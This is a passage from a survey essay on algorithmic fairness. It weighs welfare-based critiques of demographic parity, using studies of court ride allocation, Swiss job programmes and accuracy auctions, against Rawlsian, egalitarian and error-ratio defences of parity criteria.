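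The best-known of these arguments support only alpha 1, and Chen and Hooker themselves objected to them in 2021. Nash's proof assumes that the ranking stays the same when one person's utilities are multiplied by a number, or have a number added to them, and everyone else's are unchanged. This assumption arguably rules out the comparisons between people that a judgement of fairness needs. The bargaining arguments also start from a fallback, what each person gets if the talks fail, and an unfair fallback may lead to an unfair agreement.

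The fallback causes a further problem in selection. Nash's rule maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the fallback. The obvious fallback for an applicant is rejection, but then everyone the institution turns away has a gain of zero, and so does the product, whoever gets the places. A lottery solves this. If person i has a chance pᵢ of being selected, her expected gain is pᵢ × aᵢ, and the institution maximizes

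Σ log(pᵢ × aᵢ) = Σ log(pᵢ) + Σ log(aᵢ)

The second sum doesn't depend on the lottery, so the size of the benefits doesn't affect which policy is best. As long as everyone would gain from a place, the best policy is to give all applicants the same chance, which produces demographic parity on average even if one group would gain far more than another.

Chen and colleagues' formula corresponds to a different fallback, in which failure would leave everyone with zero welfare, less than the baseline of a rejected applicant. They are free to measure welfare that way, and a critic of parity has good reason to. But Nash's argument then gives them little support, because its most natural application to selection supports the criterion they are testing.

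The institution also needs to defend whatever alpha it picks. Chen and Hooker found no apparent meaning for the number outside the formula. Chen and colleagues treat alpha 1 as something of an industrial benchmark, but that only describes what engineers usually do. *Fair allocation strategies for opioid settlements*, which compares ways of dividing compensation money, takes reference values between 5 and 10.95 from empirical estimates of how averse people are to inequality. With those values, parity in the interview scenario would look far too weak if the baselines are 2 and 1, and about right or too weak if they are 12 and 11.

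Surprisingly, high values of alpha, which are supposed to put more emphasis on fairness, can make the function indifferent between equality and unlimited inequality, as Chen and Hooker also described. At alpha 1, two people with 10 units each score the same as a pair with 1 and 100, or with 0.1 and 1,000. At alpha 2, they score the same as a pair in which one person has just over 5 units and the other has an arbitrarily large amount. Below alpha 1 there is a limit to how rich the second person can be, but at alpha ½ two people with 10 units each still score no higher than one with 40 and one with nothing.

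### From assessing parity to replacing it

Chen and Hooker compared parity with social welfare as part of a larger plan to have institutions maximize welfare directly. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* they described two ways to do this with machine learning. A bank can train an ordinary model to predict repayment and then choose the loans that maximize welfare given those predictions. Or it can build the welfare function into the training, so that the model's decisions already reflect it. Neither method requires anyone to decide in advance which groups to protect.

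They tried both on a set of 1,000 German credit records, 200 of which stood in for new applicants. An ordinary model approved 70% of applicants under 35 and 82% of older ones. Among qualified applicants, it approved 82% of the younger group and 91% of the older group. Maximizing the sum of utilities after prediction gave older applicants a larger share of what they had asked for than younger applicants. Functions that put more weight on fairness, such as the one with alpha set to 1, divided the money more evenly between the two groups, even though the bank didn't use age groups in its decisions.

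The result depends heavily on how the paper defines utility. An applicant with a repayment chance p who gets a loan of size d has a utility of p × d, so a loan that ends in default counts as neither a benefit nor a harm to the borrower. With alpha at 1, the bank maximizes Σ log(p × d), and the repayment chances don't affect the best allocation, just as the benefits didn't in the lottery. The bank therefore ignores the predictions and offers everyone the same amount, up to what they asked for, so young and old fare alike. With 5,000 units to lend to 200 people whose requests range evenly from 0 to 100, that amount is about 29 units.

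Building welfare into the training avoids this, since Chen and Hooker valued each of the four outcomes separately. An applicant who would repay had a utility of 0.75 with a loan and 0.5 without, and one who would default had 0 with a loan and 0.25 without. With every welfare function they tried, the two groups' approval rates moved closer together once the function had enough weight, and the model lost only a little accuracy. The utilities were the same for young and old applicants, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the stakes differ by group.

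In "Declarative Ethics for AI Systems", a position paper in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu (2024), Hooker proposes a next step: training neural networks to maximize a social welfare function rather than minimize the usual measure of error. He also credits the 2024 study with showing that a suitable alpha can produce a desired degree of parity across several groups at once. The study models only two groups, and a single alpha usually can't achieve this for more. Suppose a third group joins the interview scenario, with a baseline of 1, and at a 60% interview rate the last person interviewed from it gains 0.7. Parity with the majority then requires an alpha of about 0.42 for this group but still requires 0.82 for the first protected group.

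Chen and colleagues don't seem to have published a sequel by late 2026, although one of them, Leben, published a book on AI fairness in 2025. They had left for later work a bargaining rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky that gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could get. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply this rule to groups that must share a single predictive model. They measure how far the model reduces each group's prediction errors, as a fraction of the reduction possible for that group, and make the smallest fraction as large as they can. This measures only accuracy, though, so a group could do well by it and still suffer most from being turned away.

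*First-See-Then-Design*, also from 2026, is closer to the welfare argument. It objects that fairness research usually stops at predictions and ignores how decisions based on them affect people's welfare. Its framework counts the utilities of both the decision-maker and the people subject to the decisions, whereas the 2024 model doesn't count the bank's profit.

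## 2020 to 2026: measuring welfare in real decisions

To judge its decisions by welfare, a court or bank needs numbers it doesn't have. It needs to know what selection causes, such as whether a free ride gets a defendant to a hearing she would otherwise have missed, and how much that matters to her, since missing the hearing might mean a week in jail or only a new date. To compare policies, it also has to weigh her gain against someone else's.

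An experiment can measure the ride's effect. The defendant knows better than the court how much the hearing matters to her, so the court has to ask her or guess. No data can settle how to weigh her gain against another person's, although a court can find out what the public thinks. Researchers have tried to supply some of these numbers for real services, but no study has supplied all of them.

### Free rides to court

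When a defendant misses a hearing in the United States, the judge often issues a warrant, and the police may arrest the defendant at their next encounter. In *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues asked how a public defender's office should give out a limited number of free rides to court. They used 22,283 cases that the Santa Clara County Public Defender Office in California handled between 2017 and 2019. From the earlier cases, they estimated each 2019 client's chance of attending without help. They assumed that a ride costs $5 per mile and that everyone who gets one attends.

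An office that wants as many appearances as possible would rank clients by appearances gained per dollar. Suppose Ann lives 2 miles from the courthouse and has an 80% chance of attending without a ride, while Ben lives 8 miles away and has a 40% chance. A ride adds 0.2 appearances for Ann at a cost of $10, or 0.02 per dollar. For Ben it adds 0.6 for $40, or 0.015 per dollar. Ann ranks first, although a ride would raise Ben's chance of attending by three times as much. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further from the courthouse than its White residents, so an office using this rule with a budget of $80,000 would spend $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

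Policymakers may dislike that gap, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let them say how much. In its simplest form, their score for a policy is

U = (share of clients who attend) − λ × Σ |average spending in group g − average spending overall|

where λ is the weight on unequal spending. At λ = 0.004, the value they used in a simulation, a group whose average spending is $1 away from the overall average lowers the score as much as 4 missed appearances per 1,000 clients. If the only choice is between a ride and no ride, the best policy ranks the clients in each group by gain per dollar and sets a separate cut-off for each group.

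The office maximizes court appearances when λ is zero and spends equally on every group when λ is large enough. Parity becomes one possible preference, and the office can see how many appearances it would give up by choosing it. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, the study with the diabetes example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated that loss for an invented city where, as in Boston, Black residents live further from the courthouse. A $10,000 budget produced about 730 extra appearances when 30% of the rides went to Black residents, and 710 when half did.

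To learn what weight people would choose, the Santa Clara researchers polled 136 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. They described a similar city with equal numbers of Black and White residents and asked how to divide the rides. The vast majority accepted fewer court appearances so that more Black residents would get rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave each group about half the rides, but answers varied widely within each party.

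This result is difficult for critics of parity, because the average respondent saw what parity would sacrifice and still chose something close to it. But answers varied widely, so many people will disagree with any single choice of λ. The respondents were also onlookers, who had no hearing to attend and faced no risk of a warrant.

The study uses attendance as a proxy for welfare. A more general version of the score gives extra weight to clients who often encounter the police, since a warrant is more likely to put them in jail. But nobody estimated how large that weight should be, and the simulation counted every appearance equally.

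### What if the rides don't work?

The assumption that everyone with a ride attends is optimistic. Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022), in *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, tested a related form of help in Seattle. On randomly chosen days, people leaving jail after a first hearing received a transit card loaded with either $15 or two to three months of free travel. The pandemic stopped the trial at 468 of a planned 4,000 defendants.

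Of the defendants with a card, 47% missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of those without one. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimated rise was 3.5 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of about 13. The trial doesn't prove that rides fail, partly because a bus pass is less convenient than a car to the door, but an office that budgeted on the assumption that rides always work could be badly wrong.

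People who received the longer pass took an average of about 27 trips in the first month. If welfare is measured by court attendance, those trips do not count, even if some were to a job or a doctor. The passes may have helped their recipients a lot in ways that a court would have no reason to record.

An office can also learn the effects while it runs the programme. In one method that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested, the office makes an optimistic estimate of what a ride, a transit voucher or no help would do for each new client. It uses these estimates to pick the best option it can afford, sees whether the client attends, and updates the estimates. Options with little evidence get more optimistic estimates, so the office keeps trying them until it knows more. In 2,000 simulated runs of 1,000 clients each, this method lost fewer appearances during learning than assigning help at random,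 and led to better policies.

Adding a preference for equal spending didn't increase the amount of data the proofs require. The office can calculate exactly what it spends on each group, but it has to find out what the spending achieves. This is an advantage of counting, but it also means that a welfare measure can include a preference for parity with little extra evidence.

Researchers can sometimes measure an outcome closer to welfare than court attendance. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, tested text message reminders and found that the share of clients jailed over a missed date fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. Measuring jailings avoids the need to assume that attending court is good for the defendant.

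### Job programmes in Switzerland

In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) studied a decision in which parity and outcomes can diverge. Employment offices in several countries predict who will still be out of work after a year and use the prediction to decide whom to help first. In Swiss records from 2003, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, which the study defines as twelve months of continuous unemployment after a programme begins.

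They used records of 64,296 people in German-speaking cantons, and simulated new policies on half of them. First they estimated how each of six programmes would change each person's risk of long-term unemployment, compared with no programme. Their method combines a model of how caseworkers assigned people to programmes with a model of people's outcomes, and can tolerate an error in one of the two. It still assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both assignment and outcome. Vocational training and computer courses lowered this risk by about 11 percentage points on average. Job search programmes, by far the most common kind, raised it by about 3.

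Next they trained three models to predict who would become long-term unemployed. One had no fairness constraint, one approximated demographic parity between women and men, and one approximated equal opportunity, which here means flagging equal shares of the women and men who do become long-term unemployed. The simulated office then served people in order of predicted risk, as in Flanders, and gave each person the most effective programme that still had room:

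| Places available | Constraint | Women | Men | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual allocation | None | 43.6% | 39.7% | 41.4% | 3.9 |
| Same number | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 38.6% | 3.2 |
| Same number | Demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 38.6% | 3.9 |
| Same number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 38.6% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Demographic parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 2.6 |
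| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 3.0 |

The percentages are rates of long-term unemployment, and the gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. Parity widens the gap because women face a higher risk and the constraint lowers their scores towards men's. Fewer women then get priority for the effective programmes.

In every combination of policies that Zezulka and Genin report, a parity constraint changes the overall rate of long-term unemployment by at most 0.1 percentage points, and in some the rate is slightly lower with it. These figures don't support their conclusion that parity also undermines efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall. Parity moves the benefit from women to men. With five times as many places, equal opportunity leaves roughly 160 more women and 180 fewer men in long-term unemployment, out of 32,148 people. Someone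 who counts every case equally would have no objection to this, but someone who wants to close the gender gap, or who thinks long-term unemployment is worse for women, would.

Knowing the programmes' effects mattered much more than the choice of fairness constraint. Giving people the programme with the best estimated effect, instead of a random one, lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 points at the original capacity and 3.7 points at five times that capacity. Austria's employment service had proposed concentrating on people at medium risk, arguing that help is wasted on the hardest cases. In the simulation, such a policy did no better overall than serving the people at highest risk first.

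The estimated gains may be too high. The simulation uses the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to score the result, so if it overestimates a programme's effect, it will both assign more people to that programme and overstate how much they benefit. It also assumes that programmes work just as well when they are five times as large, which is false if trained applicants get jobs that other unemployed people would otherwise have had.

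Long-term unemployment is a better proxy for welfare than a place on a course, but still a rough one. By this measure, someone who takes a miserable job after eleven months does better than someone who finds a good one after fourteen. Zezulka and Genin call their own approach "rather paternalistic" because it ignores what the unemployed want.

### Accuracy is a choice too

All three models in the Swiss study predicted correctly about 64% of the time. An office choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one, even though the choice changed women's long-term unemployment rate by about one percentage point.

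Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that choosing a model by its accuracy already involves an unstated judgement about whose welfare counts. If welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities, everyone has the same weight, and each person's utility is 1 when the model is right about her and 0 when it is wrong, then ranking models by welfare is the same as ranking them by accuracy. A developer who chooses by accuracy is therefore in effect assuming that a correct prediction is worth the same to everybody.

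Suppose a clinic has to choose between two diagnostic models for 100 patients. One misdiagnoses 8 people, who lose 10 units of welfare each. The other misdiagnoses 12, who lose 1 unit each. Patients lose 80 units in total under the more accurate model and 12 under the less accurate one.

Like Hu and Chen's weights, this interpretation doesn't prove that any developer holds the values in question. It also fits diagnosis better than selection, because a patient wants the right diagnosis, while a job applicant wants the job even if hiring them would be a mistake. Rosenfeld and Xu treat such decisions separately, with a utility that depends on what the person receives.

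### Bidding for a correct prediction

If correct predictions matter more to some people, a developer could ask everyone how much a correct prediction is worth to them and train the model to avoid the mistakes that matter most. But people could exaggerate without penalty. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) prove in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* that, for a broad class of models, giving a person more weight in training never turns a correct prediction about her into a wrong one. Everyone would therefore claim the highest value allowed, and the developer would end up treating all errors alike.

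Their remedy is an auction among the people in the training data. Each person bids what a correct prediction is worth to her, and the developer trains the model with the bids as weights. Anyone whose prediction is correct then pays the lowest bid that would have secured it, given everyone else's bids. People pay nothing if their predictions are wrong or would have been correct even with a bid of zero.

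Carla and Dev are patients with identical records, but only one of them has a disease. The model must give both the same prediction, so it will be wrong about one of them. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 6 to Carla and 4 to Dev. Each does best by bidding that value. If they do, the model predicts correctly for Carla, and she pays 4. Bidding 10 wouldn't change what she pays, and bidding 3 would save her the 4 but lose her a prediction worth 6. Dev could win by bidding 7, but he would then pay 6 for something worth 4 to him.

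Few people end up paying, because a single bid can change a prediction only for someone close to the boundary between the model's two answers. With more people in the data, each has less influence, and the zone where a bid can matter shrinks about as fast as the number of people grows. For common linear models, Sadi and colleagues prove that expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however many people take part. For models that base predictions on a person's nearest neighbours, payments can grow in proportion to the number of people. In either case, people the model is used on after training pay nothing.

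Sadi and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated bidders, using US survey data on income. They invented the bidders' values and assumed that everyone bid honestly, and at most about 20 bidders had to pay. When they based the values on weekly working hours, training on the bids raised welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When they based the values on the outcome the model was trained to predict, welfare rose by as much as 23% and accuracy fell by as much as 21%.

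The larger gain came from an experiment in which predictions about high earners were more valuable, so the model improved welfare by getting more high earners right and more low earners wrong. With the values reversed, the same method would have favoured the low earners.

### What a bid measures

Bids are in dollars, and a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 4 units of welfare to Elena, who earns $20,000 a year, and 1 unit to Frank, who earns $200,000. If a dollar is worth 0.1 units to her and 0.01 to him, and both bid honestly, she will bid $40 and he will bid $100. The auction favours Frank, although Elena would gain four times as much welfare.

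Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be unable to afford to bid what a prediction is truly worth to them. Elena can afford $40, but the bids mislead even when nobody runs out of money, because they measure how much of other things a person would give up, and Elena's other things matter more to her.

The developer could correct for this by dividing each bid by the bidder's income, which in this example restores the ratio of 4 to 1. That requires a judgement about how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. It also gives everyone a reason to understate their income. Sadi and colleagues suggest that bidders could accept slightly worse service instead of paying money. Bidding with waiting time, for example, would favour people with time to spare, who aren't necessarily the people with most to gain.

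The auction doesn't help with loans and jobs. An applicant who would default doesn't want an accurate prediction, so she wouldn't bid for one. She might bid for the loan itself, but auctioning outcomes wouldn't make decisions fairer, for example if a court sold release on bail to whoever would pay the most.

### Open estimates and hidden ones

A defender of parity can cite all of this as evidence that welfare estimates are unreliable. The Santa Clara study assumed an effect that the Seattle trial didn't find, the Swiss results depend on what caseworkers recorded in 2003, and Sadi and colleagues made up their values. Selection rates don't have these problems, and an outsider can check the rates.

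But a parity audit still relies on such estimates without stating them. In the Swiss simulation data, about 18% of the women and 18% of the men had gone to job search programmes. An auditor comparing those rates would have found almost perfect demographic parity, yet the study estimated that the programmes made the average participant more likely to stay unemployed. The computer courses, which helped, enrolled nearly twice the share of women as of men, so they would have failed the four-fifths rule.

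The risk that an interested party will set the numbers is more serious. A missed hearing costs a court an estimated $454 in staff time, according to research that Brough and colleagues cite, so a court has its own reasons to treat attendance as the measure of a defendant's welfare. An employment office may prefer whatever measure its ministry judges it by. Publishing the assumptions allows outsiders to object to them but gives the unemployed person or the defendant no say in choosing them.

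Estimates can also do harm when they are based on too few people. Only 858 people in the Swiss sample took vocational training, about 280 of them women. An office estimating which kinds of women benefit could easily deny training to some of them because of a chance pattern in the data. Giving equal shares of the places to women and men would at least limit the harm from such a mistake.

A rough estimate of harm is sometimes enough to choose between policies. In the Swiss simulation with five times as many places, dropping equal opportunity spares about 160 women a spell of long-term unemployment but puts about 180 more men through one. Someone who cares only about the total harm should drop equal opportunity only if a spell is more than about 15% worse for a woman than for a man. Rounding in the published rates makes that threshold imprecise, and the study doesn't show whether the difference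 between Swiss women and men exceeds it. A survey of unemployed people could try to find out, and it wouldn't need to measure anyone's welfare exactly.

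## 2018 to 2026: reasons for parity that do not rest on welfare

Some defenders of parity deny the first premise of the welfare argument, that disparities are unjust because the groups benefit unequally from selection. They think that people passed over by a selection system often have a further complaint, one that would remain even if their lives went just as well as other people's. The Swiss employment office could use a survey to learn how much worse a spell without work is for women than for men, but not to learn whether women have this further complaint.

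An invented example shows how this complaint differs from complaints about welfare. A government department has 80 trainee posts. One hundred people apply from group A and 100 from group B, a minority whose members do well in trade but have always been rare in public service. Sixty applicants in each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired (of whom qualified) | 60 (48) | 20 (16) |
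| Rejected (of whom qualified) | 40 (12) | 80 (44) |
| Welfare of each person hired | 10 | 10 |
| Welfare of each person rejected | 4 | 7 |
| Average welfare | 7.6 | 7.6 |

A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of a post in group A and a 27% chance in group B, but the groups end up equally well off. A planner who adds up individual welfare, with or without extra weight for the worse off, would want even more posts to go to group A, where each adds 6 units, compared with 3 in group B. Splitting the posts 40 and 40 would lower total welfare by 60 units and leave group A 1.8 units per person worse off than group B. Someone who counts only what the department adds could still object, since it adds 3.6 units per applicant in group A and 0.6 in group B, but Kasy and Abebe rejected that narrow accounting.

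### Fair opportunity

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people kept out of positions in this way would be right to feel unjustly treated even if they gained from the work of those who got in, partly because they miss the fulfilment of doing skilled public work. A critic could count missed fulfilment as a loss of welfare, which the 7 in the table should already include, but Rawls doesn't let other gains make up for it. His principle of fair equality of opportunity requires people with equal talent, and equal willingness to use it, to have equal prospects whatever their social background. He ranks it above the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The two principles conflict in the department, where the worst-off people are group A's rejected applicants but group B lacks fair opportunity. On Rawls's ranking, group B's claim comes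 first.

Which parity criterion this supports depends on what counts as talent. If it means being qualified when applying, the principle becomes the equal opportunity criterion, which the department fails. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces how machine-learning researchers made that translation. But Rawls was also concerned with how people become qualified. Suppose poor schools leave only 30 people in group B qualified, and the department hires half of the qualified people in each group, 30 from A and 15 from B. This satisfies equal opportunity. But if talent and ambition are the same in both groups, a talented child in group B had half the chance of one in group A. Equal prospects would then require equal selection rates, which is demographic parity. To achieve them, the department would have to pass over better-prepared people from group A, which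 the same paper regards as unequal treatment of individuals. Better schools would avoid that conflict, but the department doesn't control them.

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, place fairness measures along a spectrum of doctrines. *Fair Equality of Chances* gives a general definition in which people with the same J have the same expectation of obtaining U, whatever their group, where J is whatever justifies a claim and U is the advantage at stake. If J is being qualified and U is being selected, the definition yields equalized odds, which the department violates. If J is being selected and U is being qualified, it yields predictive parity, which the department satisfies, because 80% of the people it hires from each group are qualified. If J is being qualified and U is welfare, a qualified applicant can expect 8.8 units in group A and 7.8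 in group B, so the department still fails, but by a much smaller margin.

Derek Leben, who co-wrote with Chen and Hooker in 2024, published *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms* in 2025. According to Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, the book's theory draws on Rawls and has principles of autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. It also requires systems to reach a minimum level of accuracy, ignore irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. Leben's earlier paper, *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, treated consequences as only one basis for distributing success and error between groups, alongside intentions, compensation, desert and consent.

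If the department sorted applications by surname, it would violate equal treatment. If it used a relevant exam, group B would have to base its complaint on equal impact or equal opportunity, which demographic parity and the equal opportunity criterion express most directly. The department fails both criteria, but in the example with poor schools it could meet both only by hiring more unqualified people from group B. According to Bridging the Gaps' *AI Fairness* (2025), Leben accepts that such conflicts are often unavoidable and that organisations must decide which measure comes first.

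Rawls wrote about the main institutions of a society taken together, so his principles may not apply to a single department or model. *Towards Just AI Systems* makes this objection to researchers, including Heidari and colleagues, who build concern for the worst off into each system. Suppose two agencies can each either give Ana and Bo 3 units apiece or give one of them 10 and the other 2. The first agency's unequal option favours Ana, and the second's favours Bo. If each agency protects the worse-off person in its own decision, Ana and Bo each end up with 6 units, but they would each have had 12 if both agencies had chosen the unequal option.

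*Towards Just AI Systems* contrasts this with equality, which it describes as adding up across decisions. Equal amounts do add up to equal totals, though here the total is poor for both people. Equal selection rates in each decision don't always produce equal rates overall, as the earlier example of two years' lending showed.

### Equal standing

Elizabeth Anderson argued in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that egalitarians should care about how people stand towards one another. As *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) summarizes her position, the aim is to end socially imposed oppression, not to remove the effects of "brute luck".

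The department's trainees will become the officials who grant licences, assess taxes and inspect shops. If three-quarters of the posts go to group A, members of group B will deal with the state mainly as people subject to someone else's decisions, however comfortably they live. Paying them to stay in trade wouldn't answer this complaint. Anderson holds that no income can make up for low standing. A defender of the welfare argument might count low standing as a loss of welfare, but that wouldn't capture Anderson's view, because a large enough income could then outweigh the loss.

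Of the four parity criteria, demographic parity fits this complaint best, because the complaint is about who holds office, whether or not the applicants are qualified. The fit is loose, though, since a split of 45 and 35 would probably be enough, and equal numbers would not help much if everyone from group B got a junior post. Because demographic parity compares rates among applicants, a department can also satisfy it with almost nobody from group B in office. If only 10 members of group B apply because the rest expect rejection, the department can meet the criterion by hiring 4 of them and 40% of group A's applicants. The argument is also much weaker for selections that confer no power or public recognition, such as a shop's choice of which customers get a discount.

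### What the errors show

In group A the department hires 12 unqualified people and rejects 12 qualified ones. In group B it hires 4 unqualified people and rejects 44 qualified ones, or 11 mistaken rejections for every mistaken hire. Hellman argues that such ratios matter because a rule about how much evidence to require is also a rule about how to trade one kind of error against the other. If juries could convict White defendants only beyond a reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, the injustice could also be described in terms of errors. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, would apply only to White defendants.

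Unequal ratios don't prove that an institution used unequal standards. Suppose the department's exam divides applicants by their chance of being qualified. In group A, 60 people have an 80% chance and 40 have a 30% chance. In group B, 20 have an 80% chance and 80 have a 55% chance. If the department fills its 80 posts by hiring everyone with an 80% chance, it applies the same cut-off to both groups and produces the figures in the table.

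Hellman treats the gap as a reason to examine the data and its origins more closely. In this example, an investigator might ask why the exam identifies three times as many strong candidates in group A when the groups have equal numbers of qualified people. Perhaps the exam is in group A's first language. Hellman's measure, the same ratio of the two error rates in each group, is not one of the four parity criteria, although equalized odds guarantees it. She gives predictive parity a smaller role because it concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, not how to treat them.

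Hellman also rejects the legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal to judge criminal risk scores by their effect on the welfare of a racial minority as a whole, including the crime victims who benefit when dangerous people stay in jail. In her example, 22 of 38 well-prepared men get poor grades on an exam, but only 6 of 66 well-prepared women do. Unprepared men who never took the exam may gain, since they face less competition for jobs. She denies that their gain makes the exam fair to the men who took it.

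In that example, the gains go to other people, whereas in the department the rejected members of group B are themselves fairly well off. Hellman's position on their case is less clear, because she accepts a proposal by Sandra Mayson to make errors less harmful. She agrees that a higher rate of false alarms among Black defendants would be less unfair if a high-risk label led to support instead of jail. By the same reasoning, group B's complaint is weaker because its members lose 3 units instead of 6 when they are refused. So Hellman's argument counts against adding up benefits across a group, but it doesn't make welfare irrelevant.

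### A wrong that costs nothing

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at his club in Washington on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) cites the incident in discussing philosophers, among them Rima Basu and Sarah Moss, who think a belief about someone can be morally objectionable even if it leads to no bad action.

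The same idea applies to rejection. Suppose a clerk at the department throws away an application because of the surname on it, and the next day the applicant starts another job that suits her just as well. She has lost nothing, but many people would say the clerk wronged her.

None of the parity criteria follows from this claim, because the wrong lies in the clerk's reason. One discarded application changes group B's selection rate by at most a percentage point. The clerk could even hide the effect by discarding some applications from group A, which would wrong more people while bringing the rates closer together. A better match is a condition that Card and Smith list separately from the parity criteria, often called fairness through unawareness:

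P(D=1 | X, Z=1) = P(D=1 | X, Z=0)

Here X is everything else the department knows about the applicant, so two people who differ only in their group must have the same chance of being selected. The condition is weak in practice because X may include a surname or an address that reveals the group.

The claim is also harder to apply to software. Hedden doubts that it makes sense to speak of an algorithm's motives, and prefers to ask whether group membership causes or explains how it treats people. This test lets us call an algorithm unfair without attributing contempt to it. But the clerk's decision was wrong partly because of the contempt behind it, and a model trained on the clerk's past decisions would reproduce their pattern without the contempt.

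### When injustice shrinks the benefit

Maximizing total welfare can mean giving fewer places to a disadvantaged group because its members would gain less from them. In Chen and colleagues' interview scenario, employers were less likely to hire protected applicants. If the reason was prejudice, that prejudice will also lead a planner who maximizes total welfare to pass over the same applicants for interviews.

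Hellman calls this pattern compounding injustice. In her example, a parole board keeps people in prison longer because they were abused as children. The board is right that people abused as children are more likely to reoffend, but it turns a wrong done to these prisoners into a reason for treating them worse.

Giving priority to the worse off is a partial answer. Suppose an interview would raise Amy's welfare from 10 to 16 and Ben's from 5 to 9. The plain sum favours Amy, who gains 6 units to Ben's 4. Alpha fairness with alpha set to 1 favours Ben, because his gain in log welfare is log(9/5), or 0.59, and Amy's is log(16/10), or 0.47.

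But if prejudice cuts Ben's gain to 2 units, his figure drops to log(7/5), or 0.34, and the interview goes to Amy again. At this alpha Ben needs a gain of more than 3 units, so his claim weakens as employers' prejudice reduces what he could gain. A higher alpha reduces the gain he needs, but if no employer would ever hire him, the interview is worth nothing to him and giving more weight to his welfare cannot help.

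Priority also depends on how badly off people are, not on why. It treats someone who lost her savings in a flood the same as someone whose employer cheated her out of them. In the department, it favours group A, whose rejected applicants have less, even if group B got so few posts because of prejudice.

Equal interview rates would protect Ben's chance of an interview, but an interview that doesn't lead to a job does him little good. The better remedy is to act against the prejudiced employers, which would raise his gain and strengthen his claim under the welfare account too.

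### Rights as limits on welfare

People can accept that welfare matters and still hold that an institution may not pursue it by every means. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* contains a formula that makes this position precise. A decision-maker chooses a policy π from a set of permitted policies Π to maximize the expected value of

v₁ + γv₂ + γ²v₃ + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the value of the state of the world after each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, which philosophers call deontological, remove policies from Π before the adding up begins. A defender of parity can treat it as a rule of this kind. If citizens have a right to an equal chance of public office, the department must choose among policies that respect it, even though another policy would produce 60 more units of welfare.

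Card and Smith point out that, as usual with such rules, it is hard to justify these particular ones when they sometimes lead to worse results. They consider demographic parity and equal opportunity an awkward middle case, because these criteria depend on outcomes, but only on immediate ones for the people the institution is deciding about. The formulas leave out the taxpayers and shopkeepers who will deal with the department's officials.

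The formula also shows how someone who judges by consequences could return to parity by taking a longer view. Splitting the posts equally loses 60 units at once. Suppose it also adds 5 units in every later year, because members of group B trust the state more. Those later gains are worth 45 units with γ at 0.9, which is less than the loss, but 95 with γ at 0.95, which is enough to justify the split. Card and Smith see little moral reason to count future lives for less, but predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, and the 5 units here are a guess.

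They concede other limits. A planner has to estimate welfare in worlds that will never exist. Critics of impartial calculation say that it ignores relationships and existing power, and philosophers have often presumed to know what was good for other people. Consequentialism can also demand a great deal. A bank that followed it would have to ask not only which applicant to lend to, but whether the money would do more good elsewhere. One response to some of these problems is to adopt general rules, chosen for their overall effects, instead of calculating for each decision. Parity might be one of those rules, but its defender would then need evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

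### People, coins and rooms

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that a parity criterion could be a requirement of fairness. Hedden tries to show that almost no parity criterion is one. He imagines people who each receive a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then go to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. The algorithm ignores the rooms and no other could predict better, so it seems perfectly fair.

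Room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people at 60% and 10 at 40%. If the coins land as expected, 10 people in each room get heads:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, among everyone (demographic parity) | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among those who get heads (equal opportunity) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted heads, among those who get tails (also needed for equalized odds) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
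| Get heads, among those predicted heads (predictive parity) | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

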